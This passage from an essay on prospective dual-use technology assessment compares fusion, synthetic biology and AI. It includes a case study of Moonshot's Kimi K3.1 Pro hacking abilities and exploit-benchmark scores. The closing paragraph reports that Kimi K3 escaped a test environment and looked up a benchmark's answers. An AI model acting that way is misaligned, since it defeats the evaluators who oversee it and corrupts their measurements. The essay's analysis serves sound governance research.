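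Safeguards specialists have taken up the subject too. Englert and Franceschini helped write an IAEA consultancy report on it in 2014. At an IAEA workshop in June 2025, Packer and Bradnam (2025), of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, listed the 2013 article and the 2013 report in their references. In their draft, which the German research ministry funded under its Fusion 2040 programme, Heitsch and colleagues state that regulators must consider the spread of nuclear weapons because of the tritium, the dual-use know-how and the neutrons. The draft has a section on each. The more concrete proposals in its summary are about licensing and radiation protection, such as a checklist for applicants. A final version is due in 2027.

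This is real influence, but it came through very few people. Englert, now at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, co-wrote the draft and also wrote the short statement on which TAB's chapter about weapons largely rests. The agreement between IANUS, TAB and the German draft is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Goldston and Glaser's similar conclusions are stronger confirmation because they came from a different group. In 2025 Englert was still asking for a clear legal status, verification methods and safeguards planned into early reactor concepts, as he and Franceschini had in 2013.

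There may still be time to influence the design of fusion plants. TAB notes that start-ups often promise fusion power on the grid within 8 to 10 years, but it expects a commercial plant to take decades. If the start-ups are right, engineers are already working on some of the designs that matter.

### Four definitions of synthetic biology

An assessor of synthetic biology first has to decide what the technology is. In 2010, the geneticist Craig Venter caused great excitement when his team made a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesised genome. He predicted a new industrial revolution in which cells would replace oil and capture carbon dioxide, while critics accused him of playing God. Schmidt thinks neither view helps anyone shape the research, and begins with the definitions in use.

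| Definition | What is new | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The goal, since biologists now build things as well as explaining them | A break with traditional biology |
| Artificiality | The objects, which have forms or functions not found in nature | A break with nature |
| Extreme gene technology | Only the scale, since the basic methods date from the 1970s | A continuation, which reassures some people and alarms others |
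| Self-organization | The principle, which is to let systems build and change themselves | A new type of technology that also exists outside biology |

Schmidt finds some truth in the first three definitions but thinks they treat the field too much as a branch of biology and as ordinary rational design. They leave out the many researchers who want to use the activity of living systems instead of specifying every part. He therefore adds a definition based on self-organization, which he thinks comes closest to the field's technoscientific core.

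Regulators who see synthetic biology as more powerful gene technology might extend their existing rules, but if Schmidt is right, they need to check whether those rules work at all. Risk assessors commonly assume that a new organism will behave much like a similar one they already know. Schmidt doubts that this assumption is safe where small differences can have large effects.

His evidence for the fourth definition is mainly what scientists and science planners have said they hope to do. That is appropriate for an assessment of visions, but it is weak evidence for a technical core. Much of synthetic biology is evidence against the definition. Engineers such as Drew Endy have tried to avoid surprises by building standard genetic parts that behave the same wherever they are used. Self-organization is clearly important in research on synthetic cells, but it is less clear that it defines the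 whole field.

### From self-organization to late-modern technology

A pan of oil heated from below illustrates the physics behind Schmidt's argument. If the heat is weak, the oil stays still and heat passes through it. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and the top, the resting state becomes unstable and the oil arranges itself into a regular pattern of circulating cells. The cook sets the conditions by choosing the pan and the heat, but doesn't form the cells directly.

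This is self-organization, in which new structure arises from a system's own dynamics. Schmidt argues that it requires instability, because a system has to leave its old state before it can form a new one. He quotes the chemists Gregory Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine, who called instabilities "necessary conditions for self-organization".

Instability in turn limits prediction. Near an unstable state, a small deviation *d* grows roughly like *d* × e^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is a positive growth rate. If deviations double every hour, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three hours and twenty minutes. Some tiny influence will always go unmeasured. Schmidt concludes that such systems are hard to reproduce, test and isolate from their surroundings, and therefore hard to control.

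Schmidt calls technology of this kind late-modern. Classical engineers tried to keep instability out of their machines, while late-modern engineers induce it because they want what it produces. Schmidt takes part of this contrast from Hans Jonas, who wrote that an engineer normally works on passive material, but that in biological technology "activity meets activity". The maker starts a process and then has to accept how it develops. Instability produces both the benefit and the loss of control, so small changes to the design can't separate them.

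### Does instability mean loss of control?

Control does not require long-range prediction. Suppose a controller measures the deviation continuously and pushes back in proportion to it, with strength *k*. The deviation then grows at the rate λ − *k*, so it shrinks if *k* is larger than λ.

Engineers routinely control unstable systems. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, which makes them agile, and computers correct their flight many times a second. Many experiments in nuclear fusion, one of the two technologies compared here, also depend on controlling an instability. In the doughnut-shaped machines called tokamaks, a vertically stretched plasma tends to drift up or down, and magnetic coils push it back.

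A system that passes through an unstable phase can become stable again. For example, the circulating cells in the oil can survive small disturbances once they have formed. Living cells keep their internal conditions steady in changing surroundings, and brewers have relied on yeast for thousands of years without predicting what each cell would do.

A narrower form of Schmidt's argument can still hold. An aircraft engineer knows which movements are dangerous and wants no new ones, but a researcher who uses self-organization to obtain new properties cannot list in advance everything that might need correcting. Feedback also requires someone to observe the system and act on it quickly, which is feasible for microbes in a steel tank but close to impossible for microbes that have escaped into a river, are multiplying and may evolve.

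On this reading, reproduction, evolution and release account for more of the risk than instability does. Schmidt quotes the arms control specialists Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas, who put engineered microbes in a different risk category from toxic chemicals because microbes can reproduce and evolve. He remarks that this was already true of older biotechnology and that the new problems seem to go deeper. But the older reasons are easier to defend, and a funder can use them to decide what to look for.

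### Safer designs, or a different technology

Schmidt considers two kinds of alternative. One is a safer design within synthetic biology, and his main example is the cell-free system. Researchers take the molecular machinery out of cells and use it to make products such as proteins without a living organism. The mixture can perform some of the desired functions but cannot grow or reproduce. In their 2018 paper, Liebert and Schmidt similarly ask whether funders could strengthen research on systems that are inherently safe and can self-organize only under certain conditions.

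A drawback of cell-free systems is that they use up their ingredients and someone has to supply more, whereas living cells maintain and copy themselves. An assessor could ask of each product whether it needs living cells. A diagnostic test may well work without them, while cleaning up polluted soil may require a living microbe. This would be the counterpart of asking which fuel a research reactor needs, but Schmidt raises the possibility as a question and does not work out such a comparison.

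The other alternative is to do without such technology. Schmidt considers whether society should promote unstable, self-organizing technology at all to be the more fundamental and pressing question. He leaves open whether the right response is to restrict it or shape it. Whether to promote it is also very hard to decide for the whole type of technology, because the type includes both the contents of a laboratory flask and an organism released into the wild.

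### Can anyone assess a technology that surprises its makers?

The philosophers Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum expected future engineers to count it as success when their own creations surprised them. In 2006 they reviewed the existing tools of technology assessment and concluded that "none of these tools is appropriate for tackling the situation we are facing now". If engineers can find out what a system does only by building it, someone assessing it beforehand seems to have nothing to study.

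Schmidt agrees about classical technology assessment, but replies that prospective assessment examines the technoscientific core and can be used to identify the source of the surprises before they happen. Even if assessors cannot predict what an organism will do, they can recognise that it belongs to a class whose behaviour is hard to foresee, and look for alternatives.

This is a fair reply, but an assessor who knows only that surprises are likely can advise little beyond caution. Following Jonas, Schmidt wants technology to remain open to assessment and ethical judgment, a criterion that could make the advice more useful. A funder could apply it by preferring designs that people can test in stages and stop if necessary, even if nobody can predict every result.

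### Why one case produced better advice

The fusion researchers knew which harm they wanted to prevent. They could calculate how much relevant material a plant might make, compare this with the amount needed for a weapon, and name an agency that should act. Schmidt was looking for harms that nobody had yet described, in a field whose boundaries were in dispute. He also wrote mainly about makers losing control of a technology, and said little about people who deliberately misuse one they control. His argument is therefore more a test of the general theory of ambivalence than of dual-use assessment.

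The difference reflects the history of the two fields as much as the quality of the work. Decades of nuclear arms control had given the fusion researchers measured quantities, treaties and inspectors to build on. To get comparable advice on synthetic biology, an assessor would probably have to choose a much smaller subject, such as one organism for one purpose, and compare it with a cell-free version.

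There is no known evidence that either assessment changed a research programme. For fusion, there are reports, workshops and a draft on regulation, but no engineers are known to have changed a reactor design because of the IANUS work. For synthetic biology, Schmidt names no laboratory or funder that moved to cell-free systems or dropped a line of research because of his analysis.

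## Can the method be applied to AI?

Liebert and Schmidt count AI among the fields in which they have used ProTA, but their 2024 conference abstract does not describe that work. Judging whether the method suits AI therefore requires looking at Schmidt's general view of machine learning and at other Darmstadt researchers' work since 2019. Applying ProTA's questions to a real model also helps.

### Is machine learning late-modern technology?

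Schmidt counts machine learning as late-modern technology, the kind that works through self-organization and that its makers can only partly predict and control. Whereas the programmer of a tax calculator writes down every rule, the developer of a language model sets the conditions for training by choosing a network of adjustable numbers (the weights), a large body of text and a measure of error. A procedure then changes the weights bit by bit to reduce the error. The finished model can translate or write computer code, although nobody wrote rules for either task.

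FreedomLab's *Today's class of uncontrollable technology* uses Schmidt's concept in a similar way, to explain why people fear losing control of their own inventions. But Schmidt's argument also depends on instability, and machine learning fits that part less well. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, yet their overall error is usually almost the same. Developers plan large runs expecting error to fall smoothly as they add data and computing power. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) that each addition of computing power now also brings "stable, predictable returns" in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

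A trained model is also easier to study than a living organism, such as a microbe that has escaped into a river. The model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it, and testers can run as many identical copies as their budget allows.

Developers find it hard to predict which particular abilities will come with a general improvement and how a model will behave in untested situations. So Schmidt is right that developers have only partial foresight, but instability is a poor explanation for it. An assessor can do without that part of the theory and look at the training data, the practice tasks and the plans for release.

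Schmidt has also written about AI with Humm, Lingner and other colleagues from computer science and technology assessment. Their introduction, *KI‑Systeme*, says that technology assessment should first correct exaggerated hopes and fears about AI with facts. This matches ProTA's aim of separating realistic possibilities from hype. It is a sensible start, as long as assessors recheck the facts with each new generation of models.

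### The IANUS project on software

IANUS's most direct link to AI is a project called "IT Research of Concern", the first the university paid for through its IANUS funding line. The name comes from the life sciences, where "dual-use research of concern" means well-intended research that others could easily misuse to do harm. Thea Riebe, then a doctoral student in computer science, led the project. Alfred Nordmann, who had criticised ProTA in 2010, took part as a philosopher.

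TU Darmstadt's IANUS magazine of June 2019 describes a project to compare how physicists, chemists and biologists deal with dual use, and then find out whether software developers could use the same approaches in practice. The project began in January 2019. The magazine gives late 2020 as its expected end, but the project page, TU Darmstadt's *IT Research of Concern*, gives December 2021. The earlier date is probably from the original schedule, since the magazine appeared early in the project.

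The team studied AI, social media analysis, open-source intelligence, and cybersecurity. It adapted value-sensitive design, a method in which designers find out what the people affected by a product value and where those values conflict. The team added indicators of dual use so that designers would consider misuse along with privacy or ease of use.

They also looked for evidence that knowledge moves between civilian and military work. In a 2021 study, Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter used LinkedIn to measure how knowledge spreads from the defence sector to civilian sectors. A year later, the same three examined how AI spreads between civilian and defence research. Other publications covered American export rules for encryption and human control of autonomous weapons.

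Liebert and Schmidt can use ProTA to argue that a technology has a military use, but this research on careers can show whether people are taking their knowledge between civilian and military work. Such evidence comes later than they would like, because employees have to change jobs before anyone can count them. The university lists publications and successful applications for further projects among its results, but no software product that developers changed because of an assessment.

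### What became of the second step

Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, describe why dual-use assessment is hard to fit into ordinary software development. Many teams work in short cycles and constantly change their plans. A requirement such as "hard to misuse" is difficult to measure and may make the product more expensive. They add, drawing on work by Gogoll and colleagues, that lawmakers and business managers settle most ethical questions. Developers still make choices with large effects, however, such as which AI model or database to use.

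This is a problem for ProTA's idea of shaping research from within. A scientist who plans a research reactor may be able to argue for another fuel, but a programmer who joins a project after the company has chosen its product has much less to decide. An assessment therefore needs to include the managers who set the goals.

The chapter's history of export controls also bears on AI. After the Second World War, the United States restricted trade in encryption because its main uses were military. As civilians began to want it, the government repeatedly loosened the rules and exempted mass-market products. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on export controls, added software for breaking into computers to their control list. Security companies complained that the vague definition could also cover research on tools for defence. A general-purpose AI model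 presents both difficulties, since it is a mass-market product and can find software flaws for defenders as well as attackers.

Riebe and colleagues draw on ProTA directly but sparingly. They list it as one form of technology assessment, alongside the participatory, parliamentary and expert forms, and cite Liebert and Schmidt's view that a technology's dual nature cannot be completely removed. They do not apply the four orientations to an AI system. Their pages on AI are mainly about European ethics guidelines and the EU's AI Act.

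### How TU Darmstadt applies its civil clause

A research group at TU Darmstadt is more likely to encounter the university's civil clause than ProTA. Riebe and colleagues cite a count of 76 German universities with such a clause, but many adopted only a declaration. TU Darmstadt's senate adopted its clause in 2012, and the university agreed in 2014 on a procedure for applying it.

Researchers work through eight questions about their project. If the answers raise concerns, the ethics committee sends the university's administration an opinion as a recommendation. The clause does not rule out everything connected with the military, and the procedure is meant to help researchers think about a project rather than to shame them.

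Suppose a group wants to train a general-purpose language model with public money and publish its weights for anyone to download. Its answers might look like this:

| Question, in short | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Is this basic research? | Partly |
| Is the intent peaceful? | Yes |
| Does the project serve a civilian purpose? | Yes |
| If nobody can rule out a military purpose, does it go beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence? | Nobody can rule one out, so the group has to explain itself |
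| Does the design of the project reflect a peaceful intent? | Yes |
| Is the funder military, close to the military or a supplier to it? | No |
| Could the group become dependent on that funder? | No |
| Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication? | No |

Only the fourth question would cause the group much trouble. The procedure is good at revealing military money and influence, which is largely what the peace movement wanted from civil clauses. But it does not require the group to consider what a criminal could do with the model. Under the last question, a limit on publication even counts as a warning sign, though releasing the model's weights for download may be the most dangerous step. A university that wanted to cover this risk would have to add a question about misuse by outsiders.

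### Two philosophers on assessing AI

Andreas Brenneis, who published through TU Darmstadt's philosophy institute, proposes measures aimed more directly at misuse. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis 2025) argues that because AI is hard to govern, precautions should begin early in the research. His earlier essay, *Generative KI und Dual-Use* (Brenneis 2024), explains the difficulty more fully and names four features that contribute to dual use: AI can outperform people at some tasks, it can repeat a task cheaply on a huge scale, it spreads easily as software, and it has weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

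These features make it hard to draw a line around dangerous research. For instance, there may be no important technical difference between a drone that delivers parcels and one that drops explosives. Citing Riebe and Reuter, Brenneis also notes that software is versatile and does not cause harm as directly as a chemical or nuclear weapon. He concludes that assessors should examine particular AI technologies in clearly described settings.

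His remedies include checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they start. He also wants research ethics committees to consider dual use, much as committees review medical studies. A written plan would later show an assessor which risks the researchers had expected. University committees can review academic projects, but companies train many of the most capable models, which weakens the committee proposal. The aim of early assessment in the article's abstract matches ProTA's, but the abstract does not mention the method, and the article's proposals are closer to medical ethics.

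Martin Hähnel, a philosopher in Bremen, focuses more on how to classify the risk. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel 2024) separates first-order risks, where people can use something directly to do harm, from high-order risks, where the harm is indirect and often unintended. Gene editing to produce a dangerous organism is a first-order example, and he counts large language models as high-order. He also sorts risks by what people know, and classes disruptive AI systems as "known unknowns" because people know that they do not fully understand them. This makes prevention difficult and a fast response necessary.

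Hähnel then compares three views of where dual use comes from. Determinists look at the properties of the thing, intentionalists at what its user wants, and social contextualists at the setting in which people use it. He takes the labels "determinist" and "social contextualist" from the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker. He prefers the contextualist view but includes elements of the others, and he says an assessor should identify the type of risk, who might cause the harm and who might suffer it. Like Liebert and Schmidt, he rejects the idea that everything depends on the user, but he develops his own scheme rather than applying ProTA.

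His questions about offenders and victims would improve many assessments. His classification of language models is less accurate now, because some can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it, which is a very direct digital risk. Tests have also measured part of what was unknown. It would be better to classify each ability separately, and again after every round of training.

### Four orientations, one open model

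The following example illustrates how ProTA could work for AI and does not come from Liebert and Schmidt. A developer plans a general-purpose model with open weights, meaning anyone may download, run and modify it. The real case for comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026.

Starting early means listing the choices that are still open, such as which data to use, which tasks the model will practise and whether to publish the weights. The last choice has to be assessed before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that once the weights have spread widely, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. An open model can reach the late phase of Collingridge's dilemma on the day of its release, whereas the car took decades.

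The developer might say that it intends the model to help people write software. To identify the model's other potential uses, the assessor would ask what else a good programmer can do, and finding security flaws is an obvious answer. An evaluation of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had already given some evidence of this potential. British and American government testers ran the evaluation, which the US standards agency NIST published. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

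The assessor next looks for the source of the ability in the technoscientific core. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier infers that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. The company may not have intended to, but the security tasks gave the model relevant practice. An assessor who read the task list in advance would have had good reason to suspect that the model would develop this ability.

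Shaping then means looking for a different design. Moonshot removed security-related material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it gave versions of the model the source code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, a short hint and the program itself. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

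| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

### How much did Moonshot's change achieve?

The filtered model failed at 19 per cent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 per cent. But the unfiltered model had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and filtering removed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The model that people can download is still far better at this kind of attack than its predecessor.

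According to AsiaOne, Moonshot's stated aim is that its open models should not push hacking ability beyond the most advanced level that already exists, which is a lower bar than making them harmless. The filter made a difference by that relative standard, because it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. But a relative standard lets each developer release whatever others have already made available, so the permitted level keeps rising with the competition.

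The likely reason for the limited effect is that removing texts about attacks leaves in place the knowledge that programmers and attackers share. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how the code goes wrong, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding. The case resembles a fusion plant, whose designers cannot do without neutrons, more than a research reactor, where another fuel removes most of the problem.

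The change is also easier to reverse than a choice of reactor fuel. A thief who steals low-enriched uranium still needs an enrichment plant. Someone who downloads an open model could train it further on the kind of material Moonshot left out, although a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters needs expensive hardware. An assessor would want Moonshot's test repeated after this retraining, because the original score measures only what people can do with the model as released.

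Other designs to compare include a hosted service, where the developer keeps the weights private and blocks suspicious users, and staged access, where security teams get the model some months before everyone else. Moonshot has a serious argument that openness lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Staged access would preserve some of that benefit, but small organisations without the right contacts might have to wait. Governments can add social measures. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

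Moonshot appears to have reached its solution without help from Darmstadt, so the case can't be used to judge ProTA's influence. It shows that a developer can investigate a harmful ability during training, find some of its causes and change the design before release. The company also trained a version without the cuts, so outsiders can see what the change achieved. Neither the fusion study nor Schmidt's work on synthetic biology could offer such a comparison.

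### A technology without a single purpose

The main objection to using ProTA for AI is that a general-purpose model has no particular purpose to examine, and that its abilities become visible only after training. Riebe and colleagues report Lin's related argument that information technology should not count as dual-use in the way physics, biology and chemistry do, because its basic functions, communication and information, serve no specific end and do no direct harm.

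An assessor can deal with part of this problem by examining one ability at a time. Nobody can list everything a model might do, but developers can test whether it will help someone attack a computer network. Brenneis's call for case studies is consistent with this approach.

Studying earlier models helps with the problem of timing. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A company planning an open model can therefore study today's best closed models to get a fair idea of what its own will soon be able to do. This supports Schmidt's point that many new technologies build on older ones.

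The forecast is still rough. An assessor who saw K3's score of 33.3 per cent would have expected some hacking ability in its successor, but hardly a jump to 90.5 per cent. Developers of the most advanced models have no stronger model from another company to base a forecast on, so they have to rely on their own earlier versions and on tests at intervals during training. Developers of open models also get less warning as the gap between open and closed models shrinks.

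Testing for known dangers also misses dangers nobody thought of. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A dual-use assessment that looked only for people with bad intentions would have missed this. Schmidt's concern with makers losing control of their technology is more useful here, even if instability does not explain the loss of control.
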